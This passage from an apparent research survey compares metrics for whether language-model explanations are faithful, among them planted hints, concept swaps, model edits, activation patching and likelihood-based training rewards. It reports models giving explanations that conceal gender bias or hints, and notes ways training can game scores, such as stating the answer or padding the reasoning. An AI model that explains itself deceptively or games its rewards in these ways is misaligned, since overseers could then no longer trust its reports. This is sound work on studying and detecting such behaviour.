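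Which faults such a test finds depends on the related questions. In the vitamin example, it can find the missing hint only if some of those questions change or remove the professor's opinion. Earlier work on counterfactual simulatability, including a 2023 paper by Chen and others (a different group from the one behind REV), used language models to write the counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues instead find pairs of related questions in existing datasets, which they consider an important difference. Model-written counterfactuals may vary only what the explanation mentions, and would then miss the influence of anything it leaves out.

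A more direct method is to plant hints, as Turpin and colleagues did in 2023. If a hint changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation is unfaithful. This method found many unfaithful explanations in older models, but recent models are less easily swayed. According to Mayne and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 began to ignore the hints reliably, and Anthropic stopped using the measure with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test can't detect unfaithful explanations from a model that ignores the hints, though those explanations may still leave out other influences.

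### Comparing the reasons given with what changes the answer

Researchers can list the facts in a question, change them one at a time, and check whether the explanations name the ones that affect the answer, without asking a predictor what it expects. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses this method and opens with an example in which the explanations sound reasonable. GPT-3.5 was asked which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man, "highly intelligent" and compassionate, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in 85% of cases, age in 62%, and gender in none.

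The researchers then swapped only the genders, and the model chose candidate A, now the woman, 70% of the time. The explanations still cited traits, skills and age, and never mentioned gender. A separate scorer would probably find them helpful in both versions, since problem-solving skills are a reason to prefer one candidate and long experience a reason to prefer the other.

To put a number on such mismatches, Matton and colleagues define two quantities for each concept C in a question x, where a concept is something like the candidates' ages. The causal effect is the average change in the model's answers when the concept takes another value c′:

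CE(x, C) = average over c′ of KL( P(answer | x with c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. The gender swap changes the probabilities of A and B from 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.70 and 0.30. The divergence is 0.70 · log(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · log(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42 nats.

The second quantity is the explanation-implied effect, EE. This is the probability that an explanation presents the concept as a reason for the answer, averaged over the original question and its altered versions. For gender it is 0. Faithfulness is then the correlation between the two quantities across the concepts in the question:

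F(x) = correlation of CE(x, C) and EE(x, C)

If gender had a larger effect than the other concepts in the nurse question, the correlation would be negative, because explanations cite the most influential concept least.

A second language model lists the concepts, writes the altered questions and judges which concepts each explanation presents as reasons. Each altered question either changes a concept's value or removes the information about it. Estimating the effects separately for every question would require many samples, so the method uses a statistical model that shares information across the dataset. This model assumes that concepts of the same category, such as demographic details, have effects of similar size, though a detail may favor candidate A in one question and candidate B in another.

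Matton and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias, as earlier work had also found, and all three models gave explanations that hid the influence of safety measures. On medical questions, explanations made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answer. A list of such patterns is more useful than a score alone, since a low score gives users little to do except distrust the model in general. For example, someone who knows that a model's explanations conceal gender bias can avoid using it to compare men with women.

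The measure's definition limits what it can detect. It records whether an explanation presents a concept as a reason, but not whether the explanation describes the concept's effect correctly. An explanation saying that the model preferred a man would count in favour of faithfulness even if the model preferred women. Correlation also ignores the overall level, so explanations that cite every concept half as often can get the same result. And because the measure combines many sampled explanations of the same question, it cannot be used to tell which of two explanations is better, as the scores in the earlier sections are meant to be.

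### Editing the model so that the right explanation is known

To compare metrics, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, obtain them by editing facts in a model. For example, they change Rihanna's profession to researcher in one copy of a model and to lawyer in another. When asked "Is Rihanna a singer?", both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation that Rihanna is a researcher is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

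Their measure of a metric, causal diagnosticity, is the share of such pairs in which the metric gives the faithful explanation the higher score. Ties count as half, so random scores would give 0.5 on average. They used four tasks:

- FactCheck has yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- Analogy asks the model to complete comparisons such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". A model that still takes Paris to be the capital of France can rely on that, while a model edited to believe otherwise has to rely on Paris being a French city.
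- Object Counting asks, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer remains 2 if an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture.
- Multi-hop Reasoning uses 200 StrategyQA questions, with one of the underlying facts changed in two different ways that leave the answer the same.

In the main experiment, the edits were sentences in the prompt, and the researchers wrote explanations to match them instead of using the models' own. They tested six metrics on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. For simulatability, the scorer was a separate Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The other metrics used the model being explained.

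Four of these alter a chain of thought and measure how much the model's probability for its answer falls. Early Answering cuts the text short, Filler Tokens replaces every character with three dots, and Adding Mistakes replaces a word with its opposite. A larger fall counts as more faithful. Paraphrasing rewords the text, and here a fall counts against the explanation. The sixth metric, CC-SHAP, computes how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. It works both for chains of thought and for explanations written after the answer. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen, then for Gemma:

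| Metric | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
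| Filler Tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |

Filler Tokens came first in five of the eight comparisons and was the only metric above 0.5 in all of them. Simulatability stayed within 0.012 of 0.5, so it was no better than chance. An example from FactCheck shows why. The scorer's prompt has the form "If [explanation], [question]". The scorer should conclude that Rihanna is not a singer whether the explanation says she is a researcher and not a singer or a lawyer and not a singer. Both explanations therefore get the same score, and the pair is a tie.

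A finer score from the same scorer would break the ties but couldn't solve the problem. Suppose it gives the "researcher" explanation a slightly higher score. This is the right choice if the explained model is the copy with the "researcher" edit, and the wrong choice if it is the copy with the "lawyer" edit. The scorer doesn't know which copy it is dealing with, so for any score that uses only the question, the answer and the explanation,

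diagnosticity for the first copy + diagnosticity for the second copy = 1

When each explanation is faithful to one copy and unfaithful to the other, as in FactCheck, the average score over both copies is exactly 0.5 by definition, however good the scorer is. This doesn't hold for Analogy, where both copies treat it as true that Paris is a city in France. If researchers test only one copy, a score that averages to 0.5 over both could still be above or below 0.5 because of a preference unrelated to the explained model.

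The other metrics' results are less reliable than the table suggests. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by computing how often the faithful explanation had the lower perplexity, as it should if the edit worked. It did in nearly all FactCheck cases but in fewer than half of the Analogy cases, probably because the edits contradict well-known facts about capitals. The "faithful" explanations in Analogy may therefore not have been faithful, which makes CC-SHAP's score of 0.939 there hard to interpret.

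Filler Tokens also lost its lead when the researchers changed the procedure for Qwen. It scored between 0.485 and 0.528 on the four tasks when the edited models wrote the explanations themselves. These explanations often failed to mention the edit on Analogy and Object Counting, so the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" may again be wrong. When the researchers changed the model's weights instead of its prompt, Filler Tokens scored 0.768 on Analogy but slightly below 0.5 on Object Counting and FactCheck, and this kind of editing was unreliable on FactCheck. Most of these differences were not statistically significant in the overall comparisons.

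Larger models did not give clearer results. For instruction-tuned Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, Filler Tokens went from 0.934 to 0.358 to 0.218 on Analogy and from 0.663 to 0.942 to 0.903 on Object Counting. Simulatability stayed between 0.498 and 0.504 throughout. The benchmark results are strong evidence against using simulatability to test why a model gave a particular answer, but they don't establish a reliable replacement.

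### Self-consistency and activation patching

Even a metric that passes such a test may not measure faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank argued in 2023 that most existing tests measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree when researchers alter the input or the explanation. Many different processes inside the model could produce outputs that agree. They proposed CC-SHAP as a step closer to measuring faithfulness because it compares what contributed to the answer with what contributed to the explanation.

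The objection applies clearly to Filler Tokens. If replacing the reasoning with dots lowers the model's confidence, the answer depends on the text being there, but the text may not describe how the model got from the question to the answer. Conversely, a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down would lose little confidence, so its explanation would seem unfaithful even if it was accurate. Mayne and colleagues expect this to become more common as models do more reasoning internally, so they want to measure whether an explanation is accurate regardless of whether the answer depended on it.

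Another test, by Atanasova and colleagues, inserts an adjective or adverb into the input. If the insertion changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, describe two ways to pass this test without being faithful. A model can repeat the whole input, including the inserted word, in its explanation. Or the insertion may not change the answer, in which case the explanation counts as faithful by default. The answer stayed the same in 10% to 70% of cases for their instruction-tuned models, which shows only that the models were robust to the inserted words.

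Yeo and colleagues look inside the model instead, with a technique known as activation patching. It uses three runs of the model:

1. The clean run uses the original input, and the researchers save the model's internal activations.
2. The corrupted run uses an altered input that should lead to a different answer.
3. The patched run uses the altered input too, but the researchers restore the saved activation at one word and one layer.

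The effect of that activation h on an output ŷ is how much of the output's original probability it brings back:

effect(h) = P(ŷ | altered input, h restored) − P(ŷ | altered input)

Repeating this for every layer and every word from the altered words onwards gives a table of effects. The researchers compute one table for the answer and one for the explanation, averaging the latter over the explanation's words. Their Causal Faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two tables, which is 1 if the same activations matter in the same proportions for both.

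The altered inputs are ordinary sentences. In one e-SNLI pair, two girls hang tinsel in a room with blue curtains, and the question is whether it follows that the curtains are red. The researchers change "blue" to "red" in the first sentence, so the right answer changes from no to yes. Earlier work on activation patching instead added random noise to the representations of words. In a test on ComVE, noise made the model assign roughly equal probability to both answers, while replacing words correctly reversed its preference. Replacing words also avoids the unnatural inputs that cause trouble in masking tests for highlights.

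The experiments covered Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning, on CoS-E, e-SNLI and ComVE. The instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on Causal Faithfulness. On ComVE, the untuned models scored −0.06, 0.24 and 0.39 in order of size, and the tuned models scored 0.44, 0.40 and 0.51. On CoS-E, the tuned 9-billion and 27-billion models had similar Causal Faithfulness scores, 0.39 and 0.37, but their CC-SHAP scores were 0.89 and 0.15. If both metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, at least one of them must be wrong for these models.

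Yeo and colleagues also found that Causal Faithfulness correlated positively with plausibility on e-SNLI and, more strongly, on ComVE. GPT-4o rated the plausibility of each explanation, using the human explanations as a reference. Basu and Chakraborty found near-zero correlations for highlights, but they compared predictions by one model at a time. The correlation that Yeo and colleagues found seems to come mainly from differences between models, with the larger and instruction-tuned ones doing better on both measures. General ability could produce that pattern even if the more plausible of two explanations by the same model were no more likely to be faithful.

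The experiment used only 100 examples per task, with results averaged over three random seeds, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the correlation because the sample is small. Among other questions, GPT-4o had to judge whether the explanation accurately reflected the model's decision-making, which GPT-4o could not observe.

Activation patching only partly answers the self-consistency objection. It shows which parts of the input and the network an explanation depends on, but it doesn't check what the explanation claims. In the vitamin example, the professor's hint led to the answer K, which led to the remark about clotting. If the researchers altered the hint, they might find that both the answer and the explanation depend on it. The two tables would then look similar and the score would be high, even though the explanation never mentions the professor.

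The method also requires access to the model's activations, a separate run for each combination of word and layer, and replacement words that split into the same number of tokens as the originals. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that being certain that an explanation is faithful would require reverse-engineering a network with billions of parameters.

### When another model can stand in for the explained model

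The scorers in LAS, REV and similar measures are often smaller than the models people want to understand. Whether this matters depends on the scorer's role. A scorer that acts as an observer only has to work out what the explanation implies, which a small model can do if the argument is simple. Mayne and colleagues use five predictors in this role, which gives some protection against the weaknesses of any one.

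When a test alters the input or the explanation, a smaller model can replace the explained one only if both react similarly to the alterations. LIME, for example, estimates the importance of words from a model's outputs on many altered versions of a text, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. A smaller model could supply these outputs, but the resulting highlights would not describe the large model if the two reacted differently. The same condition would apply to the Filler Tokens test.

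Two models can agree on the original inputs without meeting this condition. In FactCheck, the two edited copies of a model are supposed to give the same answer to every question, but for different reasons each time. When Mayne and colleagues exchanged explanations between ordinary models, they used only explanations from models that had given the same answer, and these were still less informative about the explained model than its own explanations. Researchers would therefore need to compare both models on a sample of altered inputs before relying on a substitute, including alterations to things that neither model's explanations mention.

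Some questions can be studied without a substitute. The method of Matton and colleagues needs only sampled answers and explanations from the explained model, so it works for commercial models whose probabilities and activations are hidden. Its drawback is the number of samples it needs, which their statistical model is meant to reduce.

### Which log-probability scores the tests cover

None of the six metrics in Zaman and Srivastava's benchmark is a log-probability gain from a separate scorer. The benchmark could include one, since it accepts any metric that can score a single explanation supplied from outside. REV meets this requirement, but LAS as a whole does not, because it averages over groups of cases in a dataset. The LAS gain for a single case, however, is close to the simulatability score they tested.

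Filler Tokens is the nearest relative of the log-probability scores in that benchmark. It subtracts the model's probability for its answer with a row of dots from its probability with the explanation. This is the "with minus without" template again, with a neutral filler like the one in BLANC, except that the explained model is its own scorer and the researchers subtract probabilities without taking logarithms. The results for Qwen on FactCheck help to separate the two ways in which it differs from simulatability:

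| Who predicts the answer | What the metric records | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scorer | whether the prediction is right | 0.501 |
| Explained model | whether the answer changes | 0.500 |
| Explained model | change in probability | 0.828 |
| Separate scorer | change in probability | not tested |

Using the explained model as the scorer was not enough by itself, because its answer rarely changes when the explanation is removed. The score in the third row did better because it used probabilities, but probabilities from a separate scorer would not necessarily help. In FactCheck, a log-probability gain from a scorer with no information about the edits must average 0.5 over the two copies of the model, for the reason given above. REV's scorers, which are trained on gold labels and human explanations, are of this kind.

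The check on the edits also uses a log-probability, that of the explanation itself. Under the edited model, the faithful explanation was the more likely text in nearly every FactCheck pair, so this comparison separated the pairs better than any of the six metrics. But the edits were sentences in the prompt, and a model assigns a higher likelihood to text that repeats its prompt. The comparison also favours the explanations that the model usually generates for its own answers. In the nurse example, GPT-3.5 would assign a much higher likelihood to its usual remarks about skills and age than to a statement that gender had determined its answer.

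## Choosing and training explanations by their scores

Most of the experiments so far scored explanations that people or models had already written. Flaws in a score matter more when researchers use it to choose between explanations or to train the model that writes them. In the StrategyQA experiment, "The answer is True" had a much higher log-probability gain than the facts about Chuck Norris. This flaw does little harm if models rarely write such sentences, but a model trained on the score will probably learn to write them, because they are the easiest way to raise the score.

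### A game between explainer and scorer

Hase and colleagues tried such training in the paper that introduced LAS. They could not train on LAS itself, because it counts right and wrong guesses and so provides no gradient. They used the scorer's probabilities instead. The explained model is one of their multi-task T5 models, which learns from gold labels and human explanations as before. The scorer trains alongside it and learns to predict its answers. For each explanation e of an answer ŷ to an input x, the explained model also receives a reward:

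reward = α · P(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) · P(ŷ | e)

The reward is high if the scorer can predict the answer from the input and explanation together, and lower if it can do so from the explanation alone. Unlike LAS, the game therefore penalises leakage. The reward only affects the explanations, so it doesn't train the model to choose answers that are easy to predict.

They set α to 0.8 because this gave the best LAS. An explanation that only states the answer brings both probabilities close to 1, for a reward of about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. On a question with three options, an explanation that reveals nothing by itself leaves P(ŷ | e) at one third, so its reward exceeds 0.6 only if it raises P(ŷ | x, e) above 0.83. Stating the answer is therefore still a safe choice, though the penalty makes it less attractive.

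Hase and colleagues trained with this reward using REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. In another version, called approximate SGD, they replaced the probabilities with log-probabilities and passed the scorer's gradients back to the explained model. The penalty in this version has no limit. For example, with P(ŷ | x, e) at 0.9, the reward rises from 0.14 to 0.84 if P(ŷ | e) falls from one third to 0.01. An explanation could therefore get a high reward by pointing to the wrong answer when read without the input.

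The table gives LAS in percentage points:

| Explained model and dataset | Ordinary training | Game, approximate SGD | Game, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, e-SNLI | −15.83 | −10.08 | −10.80 |
| Reasoning, CoS-E | −7.07 | −6.32 | −5.04 |
| Rationalising, e-SNLI | 4.34 | 3.03 | −0.61 |
| Rationalising, CoS-E | −1.31 | 3.08 | −9.15 |

Of the four changes under approximate SGD, only the rise from −15.83 to −10.08 was statistically significant. Even that rise may be due to chance, because ordinary training with other random seeds gave this model scores of about −5, which are better than its score after the game. The researchers ran the game with only one seed, and their significance test accounts for the choice of test cases but not for variation between training runs. They also advise caution about the REINFORCE results because the training was unstable.

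The penalty seemed to reduce leakage. For the rationalising model on CoS-E, the share of leaking explanations fell from 85.58% to 75.21% under approximate SGD. BLEU fell in all eight cases, so the explanations became less like human ones. Hase and colleagues warn that training two models together may lead them to use language in ways that work for each other but not for people.

### Choosing explanations for prompts

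Choosing among finished explanations is simpler than training a model to write better ones. Ye and Durrett (2023), in *Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, choose explanations for the worked examples in a prompt. The model reads eight or nine of these examples, each with a question, an explanation and an answer, before it answers a new question. The choice of explanations can greatly affect accuracy, which varied between 60.3% and 80.1% on e-SNLI across 16 random combinations of explanations for the same examples.

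The search has five steps:

1. For each example, the model writes 40 explanations with answers, using the other examples and their human explanations as the prompt. Ye and Durrett discard any with a wrong answer and keep at most eight.
2. They combine one explanation for each example into a prompt. Eight candidates for each of eight examples allow almost 17 million combinations.
3. The model answers 256 unlabelled questions with each of 48 random combinations. The majority answer to each question becomes its "silver" label.
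4. A cheap score ranks the combinations.
5. The model answers the 256 questions again with each of the top combinations, and the one that agrees best with the silver labels wins.

They tested two cheap scores for the fourth step. One-shot accuracy uses a prompt with a single example and measures how often the model's answers match the silver labels. It then adds up the results for all the explanations in a combination. One-shot log-likelihood needs only the examples themselves, with questions q, explanations e and answers a:

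score = Σⱼ Σᵢ≠ⱼ log P(eⱼ, aⱼ | qᵢ, eᵢ, aᵢ, qⱼ)

This score measures how well each example predicts the explanation and answer of every other example, so it favours explanations that resemble each other. It should also favour short explanations, because it is not divided by length.

To compare the methods fairly, Ye and Durrett gave each the same amount of computation, enough to test 50 random combinations on the 256 questions. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and GSM is the set of school mathematics problems:

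| Explanations in the prompt | GSM | ECQA | e-SNLI | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.6 | 77.0 | 75.2 | 71.3 |
| Random search | 64.6 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 70.7 |
| Search by log-likelihood | 64.7 | 82.7 | 80.6 | 71.8 |
| Search by one-shot accuracy | 65.7 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 70.7 |
| Search by both scores | 66.0 | 82.5 | 83.0 | 71.6 |

Searching by both scores beat random search by 0.9 to 2.7 points. On the first three datasets, random search alone achieved more than half of the improvement over human explanations, so much of the benefit comes from trying many combinations. Log-likelihood alone did worse than random search on e-SNLI. One-shot accuracy did not help on StrategyQA, where most prompts with a single example did worse than random guessing on the yes-or-no questions.

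Ye and Durrett also tried the simplest use of text likelihood, choosing the explanation with the lowest perplexity for each example. Compared with the human explanations, this raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points on three datasets and lowered it by 2.3 points on StrategyQA.

The explanations that work best in prompts are not always good explanations. One ECQA question asks what Sally and Scott could do with a ball. The human explanation is that a ball is a toy and toys can be played with. The search replaced it with the vacuous statement that Sally brought the ball so that they could play with it. In two of the nine e-SNLI examples printed in the paper, the search removed the reason and left only the answer. In a StrategyQA example, the human explanation gives the length of a U2 album as 42 minutes and 52 seconds, and the chosen one gives it as 38 minutes, so at least one is false. The results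 were better on GSM, where 31 of 32 chosen explanations were valid.

Ye and Durrett acknowledge that the chosen explanations may not look more plausible to people, since the search only selects for better answers to new questions. A vacuous sentence might improve those answers by showing the model a short, consistent format. The search also doesn't test why the model gave any particular answer.

### The probability of the right answer as a reward

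Since 2025, several groups have trained models with rewards that resemble the log-probability gain. They start from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes reasoning z and an answer to a question x, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches a reference answer y* and 0 otherwise. This works well in mathematics and programming, but in fields such as law or medicine a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and a simple program will reject some of them.

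Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, propose VeriFree, which doesn't need the comparison. They keep the model's reasoning, put the reference answer after it, and use the model's own probability for that answer as the reward:

R(z) = P(y* | x, z)

If only one wording counts as correct, a model continuing from z produces that wording with exactly this probability, so the average reward is the same as before. Using the probability directly makes training less noisy because it avoids the randomness of sampling an answer.

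To train the reasoning, VeriFree takes each attempt's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other attempts at the same question. If four attempts have rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, the last attempt gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so training makes it more likely. The first gets 0.2 − 0.47 = −0.27 and becomes less likely.

The model also learns to give the reference answer after its reasoning, and VeriFree weights this part of the training by R(z). Two earlier methods, JLB and LaTRO, give it full weight however bad the reasoning is. If the model's reasoning about some apples arrives at 7 but the reference answer is 6, they still train the model to answer 6 after this reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this teaches models to give answers that don't match their reasoning, which would also make the reasoning a worse explanation of the answer. VeriFree gives such a case little weight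 because the probability of 6 after this reasoning is low.

On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a second model to check the answers resulted in 47.0%.

### Noisy probabilities

The probability of a long answer is a product of many factors, so one unexpected word can make it tiny. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, therefore average the probabilities of the tokens instead of multiplying them:

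r = average over the tokens of y* of P(token | x, z, earlier tokens of y*)

In one example, an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first probability rises to 0.05, the product of the three becomes five times as large, but their average only goes from 0.54 to 0.55.

They then subtract r′, the same average without any reasoning, and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1:

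reward = min(1, max(0, r − r′))

This follows the "with minus without" template, with the model being trained as its own scorer and the gold label as the target. The log-probability gain has no lower limit, but here reasoning that makes the right answer much less likely gets a reward of 0, the same as reasoning that makes no difference. Yu and colleagues also skip questions where all attempts get similar rewards, since the model would learn little from them.

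They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics. Its average accuracy on four general benchmarks rose from 44.9% to 56.1%. A rule-based check of the answers led to 54.7%, a trained verifier model to 54.8%, and VeriFree to 52.6%. Yu and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time and tested the results on TheoremQA and Minerva, two sets of mathematics and science problems:

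| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| Complete method | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| Without subtracting r′ | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| Without skipping questions | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Likelihood of the whole answer instead of the average | 33.5% | 34.2% |

Training on the likelihood of the whole answer made the model perform worse than it did before training. According to Yu and colleagues, VeriFree avoids this problem by leaving out reference answers longer than seven tokens, which limits the questions it can use.

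Subtracting r′ improves results by two to three points, probably because the resulting score has a lower limit of 0, which removes differences between attempts that are no better than having no reasoning. The subtraction alone should change nothing, because r′ is the same for every attempt at a question and GRPO, the training algorithm, compares those attempts with each other.

Other corrections can create new ways to raise a score. *NOVER* (2025) bases its reward on the perplexity of the reference answer after the reasoning, where lower is better, and adjusts it for the number of reasoning tokens |z|:

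reasoning perplexity = exp[ −(average log-probability per token of y*) / (1 + log |z|) ]

If the average log-probability is −1, this is about 1.20 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 1.13 after 1,000. Adding empty text would therefore improve the measure even if the probability of the answer stayed the same, unless another part of the reward prevents this.

### Useful reasoning and explanations of a prediction

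The VeriFree and RLPR rewards don't penalize reasoning for stating the answer. A penalty is less necessary for them than for LAS or REV because the model doesn't see the reference answer when it writes its reasoning, so it can state the right answer only by working it out or guessing. However, the rewards can't distinguish guessing from working the answer out, so "The answer is 6" would score as well as a full derivation whenever the guess is right.

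Yu and colleagues checked their reward against people's judgements of whether the model's answers were correct, using 50 questions from each of two datasets and eight attempts per question. On general questions, a correct attempt scored higher than an incorrect one 61% of the time under the rule-based check and 69% under the trained verifier. They report that their reward did at least 20% better than the verifier. This is good evidence that the reward recognises correct answers, but the annotators did not judge whether the reasoning was sound or had led to the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) evaluates the reasoning by having a separate model predict the answer from the question and the reasoning, much as in a simulatability test.

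These rewards select text that helps a model reach the reference answer, but that text may not explain a prediction the model has already made. In the vitamin example, the right answer is C, but the model answers K because of the professor's hint. "The professor suggested K" would be a faithful explanation, but it would probably make C less likely and earn a reward of 0. Using the model's own answer as the target would correct this. But if the model wrote the explanation after choosing its answer, the explanation could again earn a high reward by stating that answer.

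### Training for faithfulness

Training a model directly on faithful explanations requires examples, which people can't write because they don't know how the model reached its answers. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) construct substitutes from the model's own behaviour. They black out one word of the input at a time and measure how far the probability of the predicted label falls. This is similar to comprehensiveness, which measures the drop for a whole highlight.

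Three styles of explanation are based on the most influential word in the text. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, an attribution gives the word "hate". A redaction repeats the text with "hate" blacked out. A counterfactual edits the text, for example to "I love waking up early", so that the prediction should change.

Doi and colleagues trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such explanations for each style and dataset, mixed with 10,000 examples of general instructions. To test an explanation, they edit the input as it indicates and ask the model again. The explanation counts as faithful if the prediction changes. These are the shares of faithful explanations for the larger model, before and after training, on posts from social media (Sentiment140), sentence pairs (SNLI) and news headlines (AGNews):

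| Dataset | Attribution | Redaction | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140 | 14.0% → 25.5% | 11.0% → 20.4% | 30.3% → 59.5% |
| SNLI | 17.7% → 29.9% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 24.3% → 19.2% |
| AGNews | 18.5% → 28.1% | 14.9% → 26.5% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Across both models, the share rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training on gold labels instead mostly helped little or made the explanations less faithful, so practice at the task doesn't account for the gains.

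The scores after training still look low, partly because an explanation can fail the test when the prediction doesn't depend on any one word. Even with the constructed attributions for Sentiment140, the larger model's prediction changed only 30.4% of the time. This dataset has two labels, so if blacking out the most influential word doesn't change the prediction, blacking out any other single word won't either. The trained model's 25.5% may therefore be close to the best possible result.

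Doi and colleagues found that the gains carried over to other styles of explanation. On Sentiment140, for example, training the larger model only on attributions also made its redactions and counterfactuals more faithful. But the training data for all three styles are built around the same word, so a model that has learned to find this word may only need to present it differently. The experiment doesn't show whether the gains would extend to free-text explanations. Doi and colleagues think it is hard to construct suitable training data for chains of thought, because each step must influence later steps as well as the answer.

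Transfer to new tasks was less consistent. Training on attributions for Sentiment140 raised the share of faithful attributions by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on AGNews, but redactions and counterfactuals did not improve reliably on new tasks. When the larger model could name any number of words on Sentiment140, training raised the share of faithful attributions from 23.4% to 43.5%.

Part of the improvement may come from the test itself, which blacks out words just as the method for constructing the attributions does. Pham and colleagues showed that methods for producing highlights do best when the test removes words in the same way. Training on the attributions also changed the model's predictions. The larger model's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7% on AGNews and from 81.4% to 65.3% on SNLI, although Doi and colleagues report no significant drop. A model with less stable predictions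 would change them more often after any edit, which would make its explanations seem more faithful. This objection is weaker for Sentiment140, where accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.8%.

Doi and colleagues also asked whether the models had only learned tricks for scoring well on the test. They found that the words in faithful attributions differed between tasks, with "hate" and "not" common for Sentiment140 and "Iraq" and "Google" for AGNews. This is weak evidence against such tricks, because an attribution can only contain words from the input, and news headlines use different words from social media posts. Doi and colleagues did not test whether the new explanations help an observer predict the model's answers.
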